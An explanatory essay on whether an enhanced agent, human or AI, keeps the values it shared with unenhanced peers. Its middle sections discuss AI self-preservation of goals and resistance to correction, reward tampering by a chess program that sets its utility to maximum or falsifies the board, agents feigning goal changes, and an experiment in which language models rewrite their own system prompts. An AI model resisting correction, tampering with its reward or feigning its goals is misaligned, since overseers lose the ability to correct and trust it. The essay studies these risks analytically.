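# Whether Shared Values Survive a Large Gap in Intelligence: Self-Enhanced Agents and Their Unenhanced Peers

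## The question and the distinctions it needs

People who agree about what matters also tend to be of roughly similar intelligence. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have asked what would happen to such an agreement if one party became far more intelligent than the others. Suppose Ines and Paul run a small foundation that pays for the treatment of river blindness. Both want fewer people to go blind, both think they should be honest with their donors, and in ten years they have argued only about budgets. Then Ines undergoes a treatment that makes her far more intelligent. Within a few months she proposes to stop the drug programme and spend the whole endowment on soil research. Paul cannot see what the research has to do with blindness, and when Ines explains it, he can follow only about the first third of her explanation.

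Paul now has to work out what has happened. Ines may no longer care much about blindness. She may care as much as before but have found a better way to prevent it. Or she may always have wanted most to be remembered for ending the disease, and until now the surest way to achieve that was the same drug programme Paul wanted for the patients' sake. These possibilities look alike to Paul, but he should respond differently to each. He would face the same puzzle if Ines were a brain emulation (a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does) or an AI system that had started out with the foundation's goals. Paul is one of her *peers*, the unenhanced agents who shared her values before she was enhanced.

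### Intelligence and enhancement

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems where the bottleneck is thinking, rather than money or physical strength. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2026), an advocate of human intelligence amplification (HIA), uses the word this way in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. His definition includes political charisma, good judgement and empathy as well as mathematics, but not kindness, agreeableness or conscientiousness. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence more narrowly, as roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

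The choice between these notions matters because if empathy counts as intelligence, some enhancements by definition change how an agent responds to other people, and it becomes hard to describe someone who is "more intelligent, with the same values". Bostrom's narrower notion lets us ask about intelligence and values separately. In practice, Benson-Tilsen expects people to raise whatever they can measure, mostly IQ, and he concedes that raising only the measurable traits could distort a mind somehow.

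*Enhancement* is any change that makes an existing or future agent better at solving such problems. It includes treatments for living adults and procedures that make a future child more intelligent than the child would otherwise have been. Benson-Tilsen calls an enhancement strong if it adds 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. *Radical* enhancement goes far beyond the present human range, so its first recipient would have no equals to talk to, whereas a strongly enhanced person would still have some.

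### Goals, and three ways of coming apart

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means. For example, Ines wants people to keep their sight for its own sake, but she wants a refrigerated lorry to move the foundation's medicines. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog post on Bostrom's later book about superintelligent machines, the book never defines "final goal", but the term simply means a goal that everything else the agent does is meant to serve.

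Most people's goals are less tidy than that. Bostrom himself observes that people often do not know exactly what their final goals are, so someone who reports a change of values may only have discovered what they already valued. Instrumental goals should change whenever an agent learns something, and a more intelligent agent will presumably revise them more often. A new plan from Ines is therefore very weak evidence that her values have changed.

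Final goals sometimes change in ordinary life. Bostrom's example is the decision to have a child. Someone who does not particularly like children can predict that they will come to value their own child for its own sake, and have the child anyway. No discovery about the world explains this change in what they want. (Bostrom adds that the parent may have had a further final goal of becoming the kind of person who cares in that way, in which case less has changed than appears.) *Value drift* is the narrower case of a change in an agent's final goals that its earlier self would not have endorsed. The parent who foresaw and welcomed the change has not drifted, but a person who wanted to stay free of such attachments and gradually formed them has, even if they are now content.

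If Ines's final goals have moved away from Paul's during her treatment, her case is one of *misaligned enhancement*. Paul can then show her every fact he has about river blindness, and her final goals will still differ from his.

Agents that still share their final goals can also disagree about what to do because one of them has more accurate beliefs. Two sisters want their father to recover from an operation. One of them, a nurse, has him out of bed and walking the next morning, and the other thinks this is cruel. They disagree about what lying still does to a patient. Once the second sister learns that it can cause blood clots and muscle loss, she helps him walk too.

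Paul should hope that this is what happened to Ines, because information can repair it. But the repair worked for the sisters because one could follow the other's explanation, and Paul followed only a third of the one he was given. When peers cannot check an agent's reasoning, they cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or stopped caring, and an agent that had stopped caring could have a good reason to say it had merely learned something.

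The last possibility needs no change in anyone's goals and no new discovery. Two neighbours might each say, "I want my child to get into the good school." They campaign together for years for more places, but become rivals when only one place is left. Their goals have the same wording, but "my child" refers to a different child for each of them. A goal that refers to its holder in this way is *self-regarding*, and two agents with the same self-regarding goal want different things.

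A rough test of whether two people share a goal is to swap their places. Would Ines be just as pleased if river blindness disappeared and Paul got the credit? If not, she and Paul never wholly shared a goal, and they cooperated for so long partly because each needed the other. Enhancement removes that need for one of them. *Selfish enhancement* leaves an agent's self-regarding goals unchanged while the checks on them weaken, so an examiner who compared Ines's values before and after the treatment would find no change.

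Real cases will be mixtures. Ines could be right about the soil and also enjoy being the only person who understands it. Some cases are also hard to classify as either changed goals or changed beliefs. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world, and learning can change the ontology as well as the beliefs stated in it. Suppose a villager wants above all to keep the spirit of the river content, and then learns enough hydrology to stop believing in the spirit. He may have lost his final goal, or it may survive as a wish to keep the water clean. Like the second sister, he has learned something true, but he can't work out from it what to want now. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent whose ontology changes might have to translate its goals into the new terms. More than one translation may look faithful, and an enhanced agent and its peers could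 choose different ones.

### What the orthogonality thesis does and does not settle

Paul's worry raises the general question of whether intelligence by itself pulls an agent's goals in any particular direction. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He allows for some exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, while critics doubt that agents would still disagree if they reflected for long enough.

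The thesis that any goal can go with any level of intelligence implies neither that Ines will keep her old goals nor that she could end up with any goal at all. It concerns which points on the graph are possible, whereas Ines moves from one point to another, and the thesis doesn't determine her path. A superintelligent agent devoted to preventing river blindness could exist even if every known way of making Ines superintelligent would destroy her devotion to it.

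Bostrom notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible and still very hard to build. He writes that an emulated person might keep some of its human motives through later enhancement, but that the procedure could also easily corrupt them. So even someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis has to examine the process of enhancement to judge whether values survive it. For instance, an agent that plans ahead has some reason to protect its present final goals, because it will do more to achieve them later if it still has them.

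Ted Chiang's story "Understand" (1991) usefully illustrates the thesis. As *Dissecting the Neuroscience Behind Ted Chiang's Understand* summarizes the plot, an accident leaves a man called Leon in a vegetative state, and a new hormone treatment that regenerates neurons revives him with extraordinary intelligence. He evades the American government and becomes absorbed in finding patterns in the universe. Then a second man who has had the same hormone sends him a message, and the two eventually fight. According to a reader's notes on Chiang's collection, *Stories of Your Life*, Leon seeks knowledge for its own sake, while the other man, Reynolds, wants to save humanity.

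The same hormone has made Leon and Reynolds far more intelligent than everyone else, and they still cannot agree on what their intelligence is for. The story makes Bostrom's claim easy to imagine but is not evidence for it, because an author can give characters whatever goals the plot needs. It is also an imperfect match for Ines and Paul. Leon and Reynolds are not old colleagues who once agreed, so their quarrel could come from goals that the hormone changed or from goals that each man already had.

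### Routes to enhancement

How an agent becomes more intelligent can affect what happens to its values, because the methods differ in what else they change. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) surveys the options for human beings. His target is many people who are about 7 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, which would be an IQ of about 205 at 15 points per standard deviation. By chance, roughly one person in 10<sup>12</sup> would reach that level, and fewer people than that have ever lived. The sizes of gain below are his guesses, and he says he made up the numbers in his summary table.

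He puts most of his hope in germline engineering, which would give a child, from conception, a genome with many variants that go with high IQ. Laboratories might get such a genome by editing stem cells or by selecting among chromosomes. His estimate of the gain runs as follows. Geneticists already have polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants, and the one he cites explains more than 12 per cent of the variance in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, so it is a little over one third. If selection pushes a genome 10 standard deviations up on the score, the expected gain in IQ is a third as large:

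$$10 \times \sqrt{1/9} \approx 3.3 \text{ standard deviations} \approx 50 \text{ IQ points}.$$

Under his assumptions, this is a lower bound, and it is about half his target. It also depends on the assumption that genetic effects measured within the ordinary human range keep adding up far outside it, which nobody has been able to check. He thinks the main bottleneck is that researchers do not fully understand how to put an engineered cell into the epigenetic state (the chemical marks that help control which genes are active) that healthy development requires.

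Germline engineering fits the question about Ines least well. A child enhanced from conception has no earlier self who could object to a change of values, and no earlier agreement with anyone. The nearest thing to drift would be a gap between the values the parents hoped to pass on and the ones the child grows up to hold.

Gene editing in adults would put the same sort of variants into their brain cells. Benson-Tilsen expects much less from it, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active, the brain's early learning periods are over, and many cells would never receive the edit. He optimistically puts the upper limit at 2 or 3 standard deviations. That would still be a very large change for an adult who already had values, a job and colleagues.

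He is doubtful about interfaces that link a brain to a computer, because nobody knows how to write code whose output a brain could use for hard philosophical thinking. He has more hope for electrodes that link distant parts of one brain, or link two brains. A major effect would probably take more than a million connections, while current implants have fewer than ten thousand, and current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. A link between two people is unusual here because Paul could be at the other end of it.

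Brain emulation would involve scanning a human brain, running it as software and then improving the software. Skull size would no longer be a limit, and researchers could test changes on copies. Benson-Tilsen also thinks emulation is much more likely than the other human routes to produce a mind with distorted values.

His survey is about human minds and leaves out a fifth route, software that modifies itself. Bostrom imagines advanced software agents that download skills, swap memories and redesign their own cognitive architecture. Standard deviations of human IQ are not much use for measuring such agents.

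Nobody has yet strongly enhanced a human by any of these means. Companies do screen embryos with polygenic scores, but Benson-Tilsen describes the purpose as lowering disease risk. AI systems, however, already do a growing share of the research behind their successors. The AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's September article *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration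 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Even taken at face value, these figures describe Claude helping people build a separate model, not an agent enhancing itself. The new model need not inherit any goals Claude has. A system that built its successor alone would have to choose the successor's goals, and it would base that choice on the goals it already had.

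## Why a planning agent would protect its goals

An agent that uses its present goals to pick its successor's will usually pick the same goals again. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro built a general argument on this point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems to protect their goals from change, a tendency called *goal preservation*, unless their designers counteracted it. Bostrom took up the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*, counting it among the instrumental goals that agents with very different final goals would share. If this tendency is strong, Paul has good reason to expect that Ines still cares about river blindness.

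### Gandhi and the pill

AI safety researchers usually illustrate the argument with Gandhi. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he does not want anyone to die and can foresee that he would kill people if he took it. He would be glad about the killings by then, but that does not reassure him now.

A planning agent chooses between actions by predicting their outcomes and judging how well those outcomes serve its final goal. Its predictions include its own later behaviour, which will depend on the goals it has then. A later self with a different goal will usually do less to achieve the present one, so the agent will usually judge that keeping its goal is better than changing it.

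This reasoning applies whether or not the goal is admirable. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a machine that wants only to produce paperclips and is considering a switch to thumbtacks. Because it has not switched yet, it would judge each goal by how many paperclips would result. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Similarly, if Ines had always wanted most to be remembered as the woman who ended river blindness, she would protect that goal as carefully as any other.

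More intelligence should strengthen an agent's tendency to protect its goals, since a better planner can foresee more of how a change would affect it. But the argument covers only changes that an agent foresees and can refuse, which is why Gandhi has to know what is in the pill. It does not cover a treatment that alters values by accident. It also does not cover the villager who stopped believing in the river spirit, whose goal lost its meaning without anyone tampering with it.

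### Which goal does the judging

The argument also depends on the agent judging its future by the goal it has now. Suppose a machine's goal is to restore people's sight, and it expects to score 10 on that goal if it keeps it. It could instead rewrite itself so that its only goal is to keep a certain light on. That would be easy and would score 100 on the new goal, but it would restore nobody's sight, so it would score 0 on the old one. If the machine judges both futures by its present goal, it compares 10 with 0 and leaves itself alone. If it judges each future by the goal it would have then, it compares 10 with 100 and rewrites itself.

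Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, express this difference mathematically. Their agent has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each situation according to how much the agent wants it, and a *policy*, which determines the next action from what has happened so far. At each step the agent acts on the world and can also replace its utility function or policy. Everitt and colleagues compare three *value functions*, or ways of estimating how good the future will be.

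| Kind of agent | Judges later events by | Expects later actions to come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either its present or its later policy | It switches to a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | It is indifferent to changing itself and may do damage by accident |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | It makes only changes that cost nothing by its present goal |

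Their example of the hedonistic kind is a chess-playing program that finds a bug in its text interface, which lets it type a command that sets its utility to the maximum whatever happens on the board. After typing the command, it only has to make sure that nobody changes the setting back. At worst it becomes a system that pursues nothing except its own survival. The ignorant agent judges by the right goal, but it does not take into account that the policy it installs now will determine its later actions.

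The realistic agent avoids both mistakes. It values an action $a$, taken after a history $h$, as

$$Q_t(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\pi'}(h')\right].$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the world has responded to the action, and $u_t$ is the agent's current utility function. The action puts the policy $\pi'$ in place, and $V_t^{\pi'}$ is the value of everything this policy will do, still measured by $u_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less than earlier.

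Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions just as good by its original utility function, in every situation it reaches. The agent may still change itself, for instance to make its code run faster. The proof assumes that self-modification affects the world only through the agent's later actions, and that the utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification itself.

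Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the definition already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem is useful mainly because its condition is specific. An agent preserves its goals if it foresees what a self-modification will do and judges the result by its current utility function, and a designer could easily build an agent that fails to do one or the other. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward signal, could produce hedonistic agents.

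Even a realistic agent can go wrong. The theorem does not rule out the chess program tampering with the board display so that it always reports a win, because that changes what the program perceives without changing its utility function. An agent that protects its goals also protects any mistakes in them. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist correction, and if they meant it to learn people's values gradually, it will prefer to stop learning. Goal preservation therefore benefits Paul only if Ines's goals were right to begin with.

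### Agents that make mistakes

Everitt and colleagues' agent always picks the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that fall slightly short of perfection and found that the outcome depends heavily on how they fall short.

Imperfect knowledge does limited harm to an agent that chooses perfectly by the goal it has. If the agent collects between 0 and 1 units of utility at each step, the most it can collect in total, after discounting, is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If its utility function is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, it loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With an error of 0.01, that is at most 2 per cent of the maximum. This limit stays the same however often the agent modifies itself, because an agent that chooses perfectly by a slightly wrong goal never lets the error grow. Mistaken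 beliefs about the world and a mistaken discount factor also cause bounded losses.

Imperfect choice is more dangerous, because its effects can build up over time. To take some invented figures, an agent that kept 95 per cent of its alignment at every self-modification would have about 8 per cent left after 50 of them. Tětek and colleagues' result does not depend on a steady leak of this kind, however. It comes from discounting. Their agent knows everything it needs to know, but it will settle for a plan that is worse than the best one by up to $\epsilon$. Suppose it considers a change to itself that will cause a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$. Seen from the start, that loss counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, and the agent may accept it as long as this is no more than $\epsilon$. The loss at step $t$ can therefore be as large as

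$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

which grows exponentially until the agent has nothing left to lose. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 (again an invented figure), the maximum is 20. An agent with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, or half a per cent of that maximum, could lose all of it after a little more than 100 steps.

People make the same kind of mistake. A 25-year-old might sign a bad pension contract without spending an hour reading it, because a loss forty years away seems small to her now, though it won't when she retires.

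These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do this badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that no human operator can correct it. The danger also grows more slowly for an agent that discounts the future less. Still, no real agent always finds the best action, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem cannot guarantee that Ines's goals will survive a long series of enhancements, even if she approves each one.

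### When changing a goal pays

Omohundro allowed for exceptions in which a system would want to modify its utility function. An agent might have a preference about what its own goals are, or its utility function might take a lot of resources to store. Others might also treat the agent better if they could see that its goals had changed, a possibility Miller and colleagues discuss at length.

Suppose that Alice will help a machine only if she expects a reward. She knows the machine will have no reason to reward her once she has helped, so she does not help. If the machine could visibly alter itself so that it hated breaking promises, Alice would help, and the machine would be better off even by the standard of its old goal. Similarly, if two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that is known to find anything under $80 unbearable can get a larger share. If both have made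 themselves like that, neither gets anything. Such a change benefits an agent only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can observe its goals at least in part.

In each of these cases the agent still judges the change by its old goal, so the exceptions follow from the same reasoning as the rule. But a series of changes, each sensible when the agent makes it, can end in something the agent would have rejected under its original goal. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and to guarantee good faith each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. A powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks make surrender worthwhile, so the former paperclip maker ends up wanting a universe without paperclips.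 It could have protected itself by ruling out in advance any later change that it would reject under its original goal, but then its ally would have had less reason to trust it.

On this account, how much of its original goal an agent gives up depends on the other agents around it. An agent far more powerful than all the others has no need to impress them and keeps its goal. An agent that has to deal with a few powerful others will probably make some concessions. When many equals with the same technology compete on the edge of survival and fail to coordinate, any agent that keeps a goal that puts it at a disadvantage loses out to those that don't, and the survivors may converge on nearly the same goal.

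This result gives little support to the hope that enhanced and unenhanced agents will keep their values in common. Paul is not Ines's equal, so if she is the only enhanced agent, she has little reason of this kind to change. If a hundred people had the treatment and then competed with one another, they might come to share values among themselves, but not with Paul. The pressure to accommodate him would be greatest early on, while he could still stop the treatment. Even then, pretending to change her goals would serve Ines's old goals better than changing them. Miller and colleagues base their argument on stories and small games, and it depends on how well real agents could inspect one another's goals.

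### Trusting a successor too clever to predict

An agent may want to preserve its goals but be unable to tell which changes would preserve them. Before her treatment, Ines has to decide whether to trust a later self whose reasoning she cannot follow. Paul will face much the same decision about her after the treatment.

In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study how an agent could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that nobody can predict exactly what a much more intelligent mind will do. Trust does not always require such predictions. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not foresee its moves. According to *Vingean reflection*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, they could still be confident that it was trying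 to win because they understood how it searched through possible games.

Researchers have often studied an idealized case in which an agent creates a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act well. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they think it is much better suited to reasoning about the source code of a future version. They expect self-improving agents to use it whenever they need very high confidence.

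The agent cannot list its successor's actions in advance, so it needs a general argument that they will be safe. The argument is that the successor will act only when it has proved an action safe, and that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. A system that could prove this for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So the agent can prove that whatever its successor proves is true only if the successor uses a weaker proof system than its own. After many generations, the successors could prove very little, even though they were meant to be improvements. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

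Agents that trust their successors too easily have the opposite problem. Each version can leave the task to the next, so none of them ever does it. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* discusses proposals that avoid both failures but leave open questions, including how an agent could be justified in trusting its own reasoning. More recently, Amin suggested in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that programs should accept changes to themselves only when the changes come with proofs, on the grounds that verification methods and language models have improved.

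Proofs of this kind would help most with properties that someone can state exactly. For example, a program might prove that its next version will never delete a certain file. It is much less clear what Ines would have to prove to show that she will still be honest with her donors, since neither she nor Paul could write a complete definition of honesty.

### How far people fit the argument

Neither Gandhi nor Ines has an explicit utility function. People do sometimes protect their values in the way the argument implies. Someone may refuse to try heroin because they expect to want it more than anything else afterwards. But people, like Bostrom's reluctant parent, also knowingly take steps that will change what they care about, and many look forward to the change.

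The same person can behave like each of Everitt and colleagues' agents. She is like the realistic agent when she refuses heroin, and like the ignorant agent when she takes a job at a bank without asking how ten years there will change her. If she trains herself to stop wanting a promotion she will never get, which many people would call wise, and counts the resulting contentment as a success, she is like the hedonistic agent, because she is judging by the goal she will have later.

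People often have preferences about their own goals, a case Omohundro treats as an exception. Someone who wishes they cared less about money, for example, wants their own goals to change. So people probably protect their values selectively, resisting a change that disgusts them much more than one that is slow or looks like growing up. Ines would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to other people, but she might accept a hundred treatments that each made them slightly less interesting to her, especially if each also made her better at her work.

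Omohundro expects systems that improve themselves to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions. If enhancement had that effect on people, Ines would fit the argument better as she became more intelligent. But she would first have to decide how to weigh her honesty against the number of people she can save, and what to do about wishes that conflict. She and Paul never had to settle such questions while they ran a small foundation. If Paul settled them differently, each would protect a utility function that the other did not share, even though neither had abandoned anything they once agreed on.

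### An experiment with language models

Researchers can observe something like self-modification in language models. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, all released in 2024 or 2025, the tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Every run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted it and began another round or declared that it had finished. In some runs Stroganov set no goal, and in others he asked the model to make itself happier or better. He ran each combination of model and instruction three times, for a total of 54 runs. Most could last up to 20 rounds, and he extended one to 101.

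Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as stated values in more than half of every model's runs, usually from the first prompt onwards. Stroganov searched all 134 prompts from the runs without an assigned goal for words connected with domination, deception and the pursuit of power, and found none. But in 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped the vocabulary of at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty). Sometimes the model was only shortening the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

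This is weak evidence for goal preservation, because the models could edit only their prompts, and the trained network that wrote each new prompt never changed. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any self-modification, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. A model could therefore keep returning to the same values whether or not it was protecting them.

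The study also doesn't test large gains in ability, since most of the models barely improved. Stroganov had models compare unlabeled answers written under an older and a newer prompt. For GPT-4o, none of 20 comparisons produced a reliable preference. GPT-5.1's newer prompts did worse than the older ones in eight comparisons and better in three. Claude Opus 4.5's newer prompts did better in seven of ten, though most of the gain came from the first change to its prompt. Stroganov measured the values stated in the prompts, not whether the models would have acted on them. A closer test would let a model alter its own trained network, become much more capable, and refuse changes.

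The models were also poor judges of their own changes. Stroganov searched 631 of the notes in which they evaluated new prompts and explained their decisions, and found none where a model considered that a good test result might have been luck. GPT-4o kept describing its changes as major advances for 101 rounds. An agent that cannot tell whether a modification has helped is an imperfect chooser, and Tětek and colleagues could find no lasting guarantee for such agents.

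## How the change itself can alter values by accident

An agent can refuse only the changes it foresees. Ines could study her treatment for months, find nothing in it that targets her goals, and still end up caring about different things, because the brain doesn't handle goals separately from its other functions. Dopamine, for example, helps people learn which actions lead to rewards, but it also affects movement and how long they can concentrate. A drug that acted on dopamine to help Ines concentrate could easily change what she finds rewarding too. She might find soil chemistry gripping and her patients' letters a little dull, without deciding that the patients matter less.

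In *Algernon's Law* (1996), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using this connection. He guessed that particular emotions evolved to activate particular abilities, so that frustration starts a search for new combinations and despair starts an analysis of what went wrong. Surgeons could stimulate the brain area that produces one emotion for a long time, starting in childhood, until the brain devoted more of its neurons to the matching ability. He offered little evidence for the pairings, and he thought nobody could predict the side effects without trying it. If he was right about despair, the method would make a child brilliant at analysing what went wrong, but it would also make the child despair for years. Such a person would probably not grow up wanting the same things as everyone else.

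Yudkowsky had become much more cautious by 2009, when he argued that each part of the brain works properly only if the other parts behave as they always have. His example was Williams syndrome, in which a child lacks a small stretch of chromosome 7. These children struggle with simple puzzles about shapes but often talk fluently and are extremely sociable, without the usual fear of strangers. Yudkowsky borrowed an explanation from Terrence Deacon, who has written on brain evolution. The back of the cortex is unusually small while the frontal lobes are close to normal, so signals from the frontal lobes, including some social emotions, have more influence than usual. On this account, the children's interest in people dominates because something else is weaker. Others suggest that the children simply practise the one skill that comes easily to them, although that would not explain the missing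 fear.

Williams syndrome lowers intelligence rather than enhancing it, but strengthening one part of a brain could upset the same balance. Yudkowsky also expected problems to accumulate. A brain that has tolerated one change may be less able to tolerate the next, and a person whose goals shifted slightly with each treatment might never notice. Most people don't mind how their values shift in ordinary life, which is some reassurance. But a long series of treatments, unlike ordinary ageing, might take a person outside the range of minds that others know how to live with.

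### Why people are not already more intelligent

*Algernon's law* is the claim that any simple change that greatly raised human intelligence would have been a net disadvantage to our ancestors. Otherwise, a mutation with the same effect would probably have spread already. Yudkowsky compared it to Murphy's law, which has exceptions but which every engineer should know.

In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) ask why, if a proposed enhancement is so good, people have not already evolved that way. One of the three kinds of answer they accept is that conditions may have changed since our ancestors' time. For example, the brain accounts for 2 per cent of the body's mass but about 20 per cent of its energy use, which mattered much more when food was scarce. Large heads also made birth dangerous before caesarean sections were available.

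Evolution may also have been unable to produce the trait, or too slow. Natural selection could not have made silicon chips, and even a useful mutation can take a long time to spread. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a mutation that increases fitness by 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 to 50 per cent of a population. Benson-Tilsen relies partly on a similar argument, that natural selection can remove only so many slightly harmful mutations, while a laboratory could select against them much more strongly.

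The remaining answer is that people may want something that does nothing for reproduction. Contraception is the obvious example.

*The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers iodine supplements and coffee as simple improvements that work. Neither is a very good counterexample to the evolutionary argument, because iodine mostly repairs a deficiency, and Bostrom and colleagues are wary of caffeine because sleep has functions that nobody fully understands.

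Ines should care which answer applies to her treatment, because Algernon's law predicts a drawback but not what kind. If the drawback is needing a few hundred extra calories a day, she can eat more. If the change would have reduced our ancestors' fertility, it may have done so by changing their motives, perhaps by making them less interested in children or in what their neighbours thought of them. An engineer who doesn't care about reproduction might think that well worth accepting, but Paul might feel he had lost a friend. Stimulants already involve a mild tradeoff of this sort. Bostrom and colleagues note that amphetamine can help people concentrate while reducing relaxed thought and awareness of their surroundings.

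Evolution did not necessarily give people good values. Bostrom and colleagues mention the suggestion that sociopathy persists because cheating benefits the cheater as long as few people do it. An accidental change could therefore make Ines kinder, but there is no particular reason to expect that result if nobody aimed at it.

### Drugs and electrodes

Doctors already use treatments that sometimes change what people want. Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, and many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate the same receptors. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010) reports on 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. Of these patients, 5.7 per cent had compulsive buying, 5.0 per cent problem gambling, 4.3 per cent binge eating and 3.5 per cent compulsive sexual behaviour. At least one of these problems affected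 17.1 per cent of patients taking an agonist, compared with 6.9 per cent of those not taking one.

The study included only one assessment of each patient, and doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so it cannot prove that the agonists were responsible. Other evidence suggests that they were mostly responsible. Weintraub's group later found that newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken any medication had no more of these symptoms than healthy people, and the urges often fade when doctors reduce the dose.

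It is less clear that these patients' values changed. A man who gambles away his savings and begs his wife to hide the bank card has a new craving, but he still cares about his family and wants the craving gone. If he comes to think that gambling is a fine way to spend a pension, his values have changed. Weintraub and colleagues counted behaviour, which does not distinguish the two cases. About five in six patients on agonists had none of the four problems.

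In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to a small region of the brain. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014), in *A Case of Musical Preference for Johnny Cash Following Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens*, described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who became devoted to Johnny Cash's music some months after his operation. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to the music he used to listen to.

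Leentjens and colleagues published a sadder case in a Dutch medical journal in 2004. Stimulation let a man with severe Parkinson's disease move again but made him manic, and his doctors could not find a setting that avoided both problems. With the stimulator off, he was lucid but bedridden. His doctors judged him competent in that state, and he chose to have the stimulator turned on and live in a psychiatric hospital. He knew what the treatment did to him and accepted it, so the change was not value drift in the strict sense, even though he wanted very different things when he was manic.

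Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease* (Schüpbach et al., 2006) reports interviews with 29 patients before and after surgery, about two thirds of whom described some feeling of strangeness about themselves afterwards. *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* (Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, 2018) argues that ethicists have built a large literature on a few cases, with little direct measurement of personality. The causes are also hard to separate. Doctors usually reduce a patient's dopamine drugs after the operation, which can itself cause apathy, and a person who can suddenly walk again may have good reasons to want a different life.

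None of these treatments raised intelligence, and the patients were already ill, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often an enhancement would change someone's values. But the cases are strong evidence that a physical change to the brain can affect motives without going through the person's own judgement.

### How much each method leaves in place

Methods of human enhancement differ in how much they disturb the parts of the brain that produce a person's values. Electrodes that connect distant parts of one brain would kill some neurons but leave most of the existing tissue in place. The extra signals could still change which parts of the brain have the most influence. Gene editing in an adult would alter cells throughout the brain, including the regions most involved in emotion, but the person would keep most of their existing neural connections, and therefore their memories and habits.

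Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* also covers signalling molecules that might restore a child's capacity to learn in adults. He has not looked into this option closely, and he says nobody knows what harm it might do. Even if the treatment worked as intended, it might change an adult's values. Children learn much of what they care about along with their language, so an adult who could learn a language as easily as a young child might also pick up new loyalties as easily.

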